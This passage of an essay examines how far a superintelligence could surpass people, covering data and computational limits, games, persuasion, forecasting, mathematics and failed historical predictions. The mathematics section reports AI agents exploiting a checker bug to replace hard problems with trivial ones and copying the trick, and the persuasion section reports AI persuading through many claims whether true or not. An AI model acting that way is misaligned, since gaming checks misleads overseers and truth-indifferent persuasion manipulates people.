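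Another commenter thought that intelligence would still run into low ceilings in practice, and gave the example of Go, where even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. That is true, and a machine with too few resources might lose to people in the same way. But as someone else replied, a machine would only have to beat people, who face the same physical limits. AI Impacts makes the more limited claim that the ceiling is low for particular predictions, which these objections don't refute. We can't infer from it how well a mind could do at tasks that don't need those predictions.

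### Learning physics from a falling apple

A mind also needs enough evidence, and people disagree about how much is enough. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ would be 140 on our scale. Stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second, and each change carries one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received four million bits, arranged in a grid. Ten years later another grid arrives, and then more. By comparing the grids, physicists work out that they show objects moving in five-dimensional space, and they find equations that predict much of the motion.

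Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would seriously consider Einstein's.

Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Ten bits could therefore pick out one of about 1,000 equally likely theories, and 20 bits one of about a million. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam contains about seven million bits. Many of them repeat what neighbouring pixels already show, but the frame still has far more than it would take to write down the laws of gravity. The dispute with Yudkowsky is therefore about whether those bits contain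 the relevant information, since there are enough of them.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, tested the claim in 2023 by asking what a good reasoner could learn from the frames. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre would move further than those near its edge, and the reasoner could infer that the apple was a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could show that it was speeding up. Each frame after that would add less than the one before.

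Newton's theory also says that all masses attract each other, and the video would not show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, this force would move each apple about a nanometre, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the width of a human hair. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion is the same.)

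A viewer who knew nothing else would therefore see two apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, and the simplest explanation would be that apples do not attract. To reach Newton's theory, the viewer would have to suppose that an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than an apple was somewhere out of shot. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the video equally well, and so would a downward pull on everything that had nothing to do with mass. Henry Cavendish had to use balls of about 160 kilograms, and shield them from draughts, to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories took even more precise measurements, such as detecting that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

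titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have recovered Einstein's theory from them.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that three frames would be enough to know how gravity works. Yudkowsky makes only the weaker claim that an ideal reasoner would consider general relativity, which may be right. A mind that went through all the simple laws would come across it, and Einstein started from the fact that objects of different weights fall at the same rate. But the theory would be of little use while countless others fit the video equally well. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner also checks every computable theory, which no real machine could do.

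We can learn more about real machines by asking how much people overlook in data they already have. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and Einstein was the first to explain the discrepancy correctly, in 1915. Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry that Einstein used in 1854. Einstein also depended on later physics, so even a much better reasoner might have needed some of those 56 years, but probably not all. A superintelligence could make discoveries of this kind wherever existing records already contained the evidence.

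### When more data do not help

Some gaps in knowledge don't shrink as people collect more data. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. His true support could therefore have been anywhere from 0.7%, if everyone else opposed him, to 99.4%, if everyone else supported him. A poll a thousand times larger with the same response rate would leave the same range.

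No mind could narrow this range by reasoning about the answers alone. It would need either a different kind of data, such as a follow-up survey of people who had not responded, or an assumption about them. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond have the same views as respondents of similar age, education and so on. Dominitz and Manski do not find this credible and prefer weaker assumptions, which give a less precise answer that is easier to believe. For example, if support among respondents and nonrespondents differed by no more than 5 percentage points, Trump's true support would have been between 49.5% and 59.3%.

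Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another. Assigning drugs at random shows how they differ on average, but only if patients take what they are given and stay in the trial, and many do not. Climate scientists have only one climate history to study, and several models may fit it about equally well.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will do better than people at such problems, since the systems' designers mostly rely on the pollsters' assumption. They allow that a future kind of AI might find a better approach. Their argument is strongest about the range itself, which follows from arithmetic. Their comparison of people and machines is weaker, because judging which assumptions are credible takes background knowledge. A machine that knew how similar people had voted, and why they avoided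 pollsters, might be able to justify a much smaller difference than 5 points.

### Hard problems and unanswerable questions

Mathematics limits every mind that works like a computer, however much it has observed. The best-known example is the halting problem, the task of telling whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone wrote a tester that always gave the right answer. It would then be possible to write a program that ran the tester on its own code and did the opposite, stopping if the answer was "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer was "stops". The tester would be wrong about that program, so no perfect tester can exist.

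No single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a pocket calculator. But programmers often prove that a particular program will stop, and a better mind could do so for many more. Similarly, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements that cannot be proved or disproved from those axioms. Mathematicians do encounter such statements, but most problems that engineers and scientists want to solve do not seem to depend on them.

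Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. A driver who has to visit 20 towns, including home, and return to the start has about 60 million billion possible routes. Nobody knows a method that always finds the shortest route quickly when there are many towns, and most computer scientists think none exists, though this hasn't been proved. Yet the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has used software to find a route through 1.9 million places around the world that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one, so a superintelligence could barely improve on it.

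As Genewein and colleagues point out, limits of this kind often describe only the worst case, and approximate answers may be much easier to find. But some problems are hard even to approximate. A planner might have to make many yes-or-no choices to satisfy as many as possible of a long list of demands. Each demand depends on three of the choices and fails for only one of the eight ways of making them. Tossing a coin for every choice would satisfy seven-eighths of the demands on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P is not equal to NP, as is widely believed, no fast method can guarantee doing noticeably better on every list, even when all the demands can be satisfied at once.

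If the conjecture is true, the best possible fast planner could therefore guarantee hardly better results than flipping a coin. It might still do far better on the lists that come up in real life, because real problems usually have patterns that a good method can use. People who want a problem to stay hard have to design it that way. A modern cipher may have 2^128 possible keys, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second could take ten trillion years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, and a thief could also get the key by finding a written copy.

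Researchers can also mistake the limits of their own methods for limits on every mind. Many accept the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to check whether any plan can satisfy every demand on a list like the planner's grows exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of choices. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. These may contain mistakes. If one is correct, some problems that experts thought were out of reach will be easier than expected, though not necessarily easy.

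Impossibility proofs rule out some powers that people sometimes imagine a superintelligence would have, such as a guaranteed way to find every fault in every program. The commenter who defended steering in the pinball discussion was suspicious of all arguments from such proofs and thought that people usually read too much into them. That criticism is fair when someone uses the halting problem to argue that AI cannot be dangerous.

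### Experiments and time

Many questions can only be answered by trying something and waiting for the result. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks more intelligence often doesn't help without other things, just as more pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. He suggests asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence if everything else stayed the same, which he calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". He lists five factors that could limit a very intelligent machine.

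| Factor | Example | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Choose better experiments, or find faster substitutes |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack results from larger accelerators | Design the instruments and get more from existing results |
| Intrinsic complexity | The paths of three bodies attracting each other can be chaotic | Predict only slightly further ahead |
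| Constraints from humans | New drugs need trials and official approval | Make trials quicker, or persuade people to change the rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks machines will get around many of them in time. Physical laws are the clear exception, and chaos is another wherever success depends on long-range prediction. People already get around the remaining three to some extent. Human rules, unlike the others, restrain only those who follow them, so they would slow an obedient machine more than a disobedient one.

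The benefit of thinking faster depends on how much of a project is spent waiting. Suppose a research project takes ten years, with eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would still need two years, so it would be only five times as fast. It could reduce the waiting by choosing better experiments, and if it needed only half as many, it might finish in one year. It could also run several at once if they didn't depend on each other's results. Simulations could replace some experiments, but Genewein and colleagues warn that living things, economies and societies may be too complicated to simulate accurately enough.

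A commenter in the pinball discussion noted that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. A perfect designer would save at most two days if those later steps took just as long. A designer who understood the human body well enough to predict side effects could save much more, because smaller or shorter trials might then be safe.

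Amodei guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. His company sells AI, and no experiment has tested his guess. But it is much more modest than the thousandfold or millionfold gains that hardware comparisons suggest, because he expected experiments and institutions to remain slow.

Genewein and colleagues concede that their list does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Physics does not obviously require people to age, since bodies can use energy from food to repair themselves. Hydras, small freshwater relatives of jellyfish, show little or no sign of ageing in laboratories. Chaos inside cells might not prevent a cure if a treatment could keep correcting the damage. But a trial to show that people who start treatment at 40 can live to 150 would take 110 years. To finish sooner, researchers would need an earlier sign that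 predicts lifespan, and nobody knows how reliable such a sign could be.

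## Tasks on which machines have passed the best people

Contests between machines and people are more direct evidence than estimates of computing power, which don't show how much better than people a machine could be at a particular task. If a machine beats the best person at a task, the room for improvement over human performance is at least as large as the machine's lead. It may be much larger, since the machine may be far from perfect. A machine's failure to beat people is harder to interpret, because people may already be close to the best possible performance or the machine's designers may have run out of ideas.

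### Draughts, chess and Go

The best human players of draughts (checkers) had very little room to improve. Marion Tinsley, the dominant player of the twentieth century, lost fewer than ten games in more than forty years. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that neither side can force a win, so even a perfect opponent could have beaten Tinsley only in the rare games where he made a mistake.

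Chess leaves machines more room to surpass the best people. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record with an Elo rating of 2,882, while the best programs are rated about 3,600 on the lists that rank programs. The ratings come from separate groups of players, so the gap is approximate. Taken at face value, it means Carlsen would score one or two points in a hundred games against one of these programs.

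Nobody knows how far the best programs are from perfect chess. Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search an impossibly large number of continuations. But the top programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from positions that favour one side. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect player could not score much better against today's programs than they score against each other. If it won one game in ten and drew the rest, it would take 55% of the points, a lead of only 35 Elo points.

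The gap is wider in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human rating below 3,900 and the rating of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, at 5,185. The difference implies odds of about 1,600 to 1 in the program's favor. Researchers can measure such a high rating only by having programs play each other, because people lose every game.

Superhuman Go programs also differed widely in strength. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, an earlier version called AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. After his defeat, Ke Jie said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". People had played Go for thousands of years, but the best human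 player was still far below the highest possible level of play.

These ratings describe ordinary games, and a machine that is far ahead on average can still have a weakness that a good amateur can exploit. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, another superhuman Go program. He used a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction, and the program did not react until it was too late.

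### Games played at a handicap

Once a program wins almost every even game, those results no longer show how much it is improving, but handicap games still do. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, to start without some of its pieces, which chess players call giving odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these versions on his home computers, has published the results.

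| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time per player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 |
| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 |
| A queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Xiong won 20–14 |

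The first two results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In the slower games, Leela played up to 12 opponents at once and moved quickly, while the people could take their time. The third comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong succeeded. Kaufman also estimates that in fast games, when Leela starts without its queen, a person must be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even.

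More time helps human players a great deal. In games with rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points worse at the slow time limit than at the fast one. In the queen-for-knight games, its rating was more than 100 points lower when opponents had an extra second for each move. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a rook is a fair handicap against a player rated about 2,400, and a knight against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin, a grandmaster, was leading a January 2025 match at knight odds 4–3 with one game left.

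Leela wins these games with moves that would not be the best against a perfect opponent. According to Matthew Sadler's blog, keeping up the tension matters much more in odds chess than finding the best move, and the side with fewer pieces must often accept an even worse position to get winning chances. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by another chess program, while some players who scored 90% or more lost.

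A perfect player with an extra rook would win every time. Leela can make up for the missing rook only because its opponents make mistakes, and they make fewer when they have time to think. People might need a larger advantage in a real conflict than in chess, where they can see the whole board and have studied the game since childhood. But in a real conflict they could also bring in reinforcements, which the rules of chess forbid.

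### Whether people can learn what the machines know

A machine's lead might not last if people could learn what makes it better. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach grandmasters some of the ideas used by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They called each pattern a concept and kept those that passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to play better in new positions of the same type after training on examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that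 people did not already know it. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. The one who improved most went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and the one who improved least went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

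In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king's position, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they had not thought of combining them in this way.

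The experiment had no comparison group, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely with players who already look for unusual ideas. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. More importantly, the researchers had selected concepts that could be taught, at least to another program. People can evidently learn some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

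Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used the program KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the best move the program could find. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game, and these new moves improved more than the others.

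The professionals' play also improved on the 60% of moves where they disagreed with KataGo, in later positions nobody had seen before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the line KataGo recommended, so they had not simply memorised the program's moves. *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate study that supports the view that the programs caused the improvement. Players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

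So the professionals had not been at the human limit, even though they had hardly improved for decades. A long plateau among the best people in a field is poor evidence that they have reached that limit. But the professionals did not catch up with the machines. *Computers and chess masters* cites work that found the average quality of moves rose by about two percentage points, then levelled off in less than two years. Younger players gained more than older ones.

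Go is unusually easy to learn from a machine, since a player can have a program analyze any position in seconds. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that professionals have chosen the same moves as Go programs much more often since 2017. Outside games, *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* finds few examples of people adopting strategies that machines discovered.

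### Persuasion

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so results in games may overstate how far machines could surpass people in everyday work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that machines could outperform people by as wide a margin as in chess on only a few real-world tasks. They think trained people are already near the limit in some important fields because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

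Newer evidence shows that trained people can lose to AI systems at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. Some were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies that everyone discussed and had about eight paid hours to research them.

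| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects are measured against conversations with a chatbot about an unrelated topic. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

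The AI's main advantage was speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and it made little difference whether the claims were true.

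At equal speed, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since people may be close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be in 50 words. But Hackenburg and colleagues had told the AI to rely on information, which works less well in short messages, and another strategy might have worked better. Outside an experiment, a machine also doesn't have to write at human speed.

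They also let participants who had earned a £1 bonus give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the policies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Participants had also volunteered for these conversations and were talking to strangers. A friend or an experienced negotiator might be more persuasive than a debater.

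The idea that trained people leave machines little room to do better does not hold for persuasion by text. Narayanan and Kapoor could still say that their narrower prediction holds, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interests, and giving away a few pence barely is. We don't know how much more persuasive than the AI a persuader could be. The limit is full agreement, but people moved by about 13 points on average, so most of them were far from it.

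### Forecasting

Forecasting fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

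The first part is unavoidable. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who says 60% can expect 0.22. Perfect knowledge of the chances would improve the second forecaster's expected score by only 0.01.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on its test, where lower scores are better. The best AI model scored 0.101. The models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute estimated that if that trend continued, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

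Even if machines clearly beat the best human forecasters, we would not know how much better forecasts could get. Nobody knows the true chance of most events, so nobody can calculate the lowest possible score. The "true chance" also depends on what a forecaster can know. An election may look like a coin toss to someone who reads the newspapers, while someone with better data about voters may be nearly certain of the result. A mind that could get such data could improve more than the formula suggests, until it reached limits such as chaos.

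### Unsolved mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics test whether AI can do something that no person has managed. By September 2026, AI systems had solved almost all the problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test whose problems have known answers. That month Epoch AI, which runs the test, published results on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems, of which AI solved two in a run with a fixed budget.

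OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. This number can't be compared with Epoch's two successes unless we know how many problems the model attempted, how hard they were and how much computing it used. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, the proof-checking language. OpenAI has warned that the others may contain errors, and independent mathematicians had no time to check them thoroughly on the first day.

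Even with a computer check, someone must make sure that the statement in Lean means what the mathematician intended, and the checking software can have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the method. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

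An AI that correctly solves an unsolved problem has gone beyond what mathematicians had published. This does not always show that it is better than they are, because many unsolved problems have attracted only a few people for a few weeks. Solving a problem that generations of experts had worked on would be much stronger evidence. The two solutions out of 68 suggest that mathematics has room for results beyond what people have achieved, and that AI could not yet reach most of them at that price.

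### Whether training on human text sets a ceiling

Language models learn by predicting the next word in text that people wrote. A model that did this perfectly would write exactly as people do, so it might seem unable to ever become more capable than they are.

Yudkowsky replied in 2023 that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a textbook author multiplies 83 by 97 and writes, "8,051 is the product of 83 and 97." The author only had to multiply, but a model that has read as far as "the product of" must find the factors to predict the rest. Nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time when the numbers are much larger. Similarly, a scientist can write down the result of an experiment after seeing it, while the model has to predict it. Predicting human text perfectly could therefore require more ability than the people who wrote it had. Training may not produce that ability,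 however, because a model can get the hard words wrong.

Models can also do better than the people they learn from by combining their judgments. If three people each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 78% of the time, but combining judgments doesn't remove the mistakes people share. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on online chess games by players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at a level of about 1,500 when set to choose the most likely moves. But a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because their moves were less varied.

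A third reply is that machines can learn from results, without human examples. AlphaZero began with only the rules of its games. Its network suggested moves, a search looked ahead to find better ones, and training made the network more likely to suggest those better moves. By repeating this process, AlphaZero became better than every human player. Genewein and colleagues say that training on artificial tasks has begun to overtake general training on text as the largest use of computing in AI development. A language model trained this way learns to do more than predict what people would write.

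The difficulty is finding a reliable way to check results. The rules of chess determine who won, and the proof checker Lean can usually verify whether a proof is valid, but no comparable test can immediately show whether an economic policy or a theory of history is right. Training a model repeatedly on its own text, without a way to tell good answers from bad ones, can make it worse.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss a deeper version of the worry, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models are very good at combining concepts that people have already put into words, but according to this hypothesis they may be unable to form new basic concepts from raw observations, as people did with force and gravity. If so, a single model might never get much beyond human level except in speed and memory, although a large group of models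 still could.

They think a modern model trained on an equal amount of text, but containing only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics. That is probably right, but a scholar who had only books from 1650 and could make no new observations would not have discovered quantum mechanics either. A fairer comparison would give the model instruments and a few centuries, or some faster substitute for them.

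AlphaZero is partial evidence against the barrier, because it formed chess concepts that grandmasters described as new. But it had the exact rules of chess and could play millions of games, whereas nobody has the complete rules of the physical world. If machines have to test new concepts by experiment, as Lerchner's hypothesis suggests, the barrier might slow them down without stopping them at any particular level.

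### How wide the human range is

Machines have now crossed the whole range of human ability at several tasks. How long they took bears on Yudkowsky's picture, in which the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same on the scale that matters, so AI should pass from one to the other very quickly. Scott Alexander explains in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* why he once found this convincing. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

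Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked at the historical record and found that machines in many fields have spent decades between mediocre and brilliant. Chess programs took about 50 years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually before AlphaGo.

Grace suggests that people can differ greatly in ability because they carry different harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but we can't infer from that how hard it would be to build a better one. If Grace is right, the similarity of human brains is weak evidence of how quickly AI should improve.

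Alexander considers two other explanations for why machines often spend a long time between the worst and best humans at a task. Human brains may be so badly suited to chess that a weak player uses very little of the brain's power on it, while a strong player has learned to use more. He doubts that this fully explains the pattern, because self-driving cars also spent a long time between the worst and best human drivers, and brains are well suited to steering around objects. Alternatively, machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance happens to fall within the human range. He finds it surprising that this would happen so often.

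One of his readers gave a good reason why it would, which is that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning. Nobody organises a contest in adding up spreadsheets, because machines would win at once, and until recently nobody would have organised one in political charm, because machines would have lost. The well-known comparisons therefore come from tasks where machines were near the human level for some time.

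Alexander leans towards thinking that the human range is enormous, because people are so far beyond other animals that even the gap between an average person and Einstein might be as great as that between a mouse and an average person. He tries to check this with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with its body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. As with chess ratings, the result depends on the scale. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is the larger one as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

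Measuring how long machines take to cross the human range avoids this problem, but that time depends on the difficulty of the engineering as well as the width of the range. Early chess programs gained strength mainly by looking further ahead. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions to search, so exponential growth in computing power produced only steady progress. Better methods can shorten the crossing. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that earlier AI systems could not match professional debaters. IBM's Project Debater was the leading example in 2021, and by 2026 ordinary commercial models were beating world champions in text debates. So although the crossing took fifty years in chess, it may not be slow in other tasks.

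## Past inventions as evidence that capabilities cannot be foreseen

AlphaZero's moves surprised grandmasters, but everyone knew beforehand which moves were legal. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of what is possible. The usual argument that people cannot write one is that well-informed people have repeatedly failed to foresee what engineers would do a few decades later. If a much more intelligent mind would be as far ahead of us as those engineers were of the people before them, any list we make now of what it could do probably has large gaps.

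The argument combines a claim about history with an analogy, and either could be wrong. It also tends to confuse failing to think of something that later happened with thinking of it and dismissing it. The claim that capabilities cannot be foreseen is about the first mistake, so a scientist's dismissal of an idea that was already in the newspapers is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

### Comte on the stars

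In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could learn the shapes, sizes and movements of the stars, but "we shall never be able by any means to study their chemical composition". His reason, given in the American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction*, was that all study of the stars must come down to visual observation. He was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but he wrongly assumed that a star's light could not show what the star was made of.

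When a prism spreads sunlight into a band of colours, thin dark lines cross the band, and each chemical element produces its own set of lines. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, points out that Joseph Fraunhofer had already published studies of these lines and shown that they differ between Betelgeuse and Sirius. Comte had apparently not read these studies, and nobody yet knew what caused the lines. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff matched two dark lines in sunlight with the bright lines that sodium produces in a laboratory, and by 1861 he had also found iron, calcium and several other metals in the Sun. In 1864 William Huggins and William Miller reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, five of them correctly.

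This is a good example for the claim that capabilities cannot be foreseen. A careful thinker reasoned from what he knew, and within 30 years a method he had not imagined proved him wrong.

### Newcomb and The New York Times on flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued against flying machines in *The Independent*, a New York magazine, on 22 October 1903. He reprinted most of the essay in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. He argued that doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so a small model that flies proves little about whether a larger one could carry a person. He also asked how a machine held up only by its speed could stop without crashing.

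The geometry is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed. The doubled machine has twice as much weight on each square metre of wing, so it has to fly only about 1.4 times as fast. As for landing, the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had already made some 2,000 glides and walked away from nearly all of them.

Newcomb said that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" would make a practical flying machine, but he allowed that a new discovery might, which people usually forget. Eight weeks later the Wright brothers flew 260 metres with wood, cloth and a petrol engine, all of which were already known.

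The *New York Times* also dismissed attempts to build a flying machine. On 9 October 1903, after a failed trial by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, it published an editorial titled *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. The writer supposed that a bird might need 1,000 to 10,000 years to evolve flight, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years. The writer was being sarcastic and had no evidence for any of these numbers. A week before the Wrights flew, a second editorial, quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), advised Langley to stop wasting his time.

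People who followed research on flight were better informed. Ptak (2020) describes a March 1903 article in which a specialist named Nimführ reported that the Wrights had made about 700 flights in their newest glider, the longest covering 189 metres in 26 seconds. He praised their control of the glider and said that flying several kilometres would require an engine. Even so, Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years.

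Everyone in this story had thought of flight, which people had imagined since the myth of Icarus. In an earlier magazine article, *Is the Airship Coming?*, Newcomb wrote that someone in 1800 trying to imagine the coming century's inventions would probably have given a prominent place to flying machines, but not to the railway or the telegraph. So Newcomb, one of the best-known examples of a bad forecaster, believed something close to the claim that capabilities cannot be foreseen, and used it to argue that the inventions people imagine are not the ones they get.

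The Wrights did fail to foresee what their machine would be for. *Another Hope Fading*, a newspaper item from the time, quotes them as expecting it to be useful mainly in war and for reaching inaccessible places. They did not think it would revolutionise transport.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi on nuclear energy

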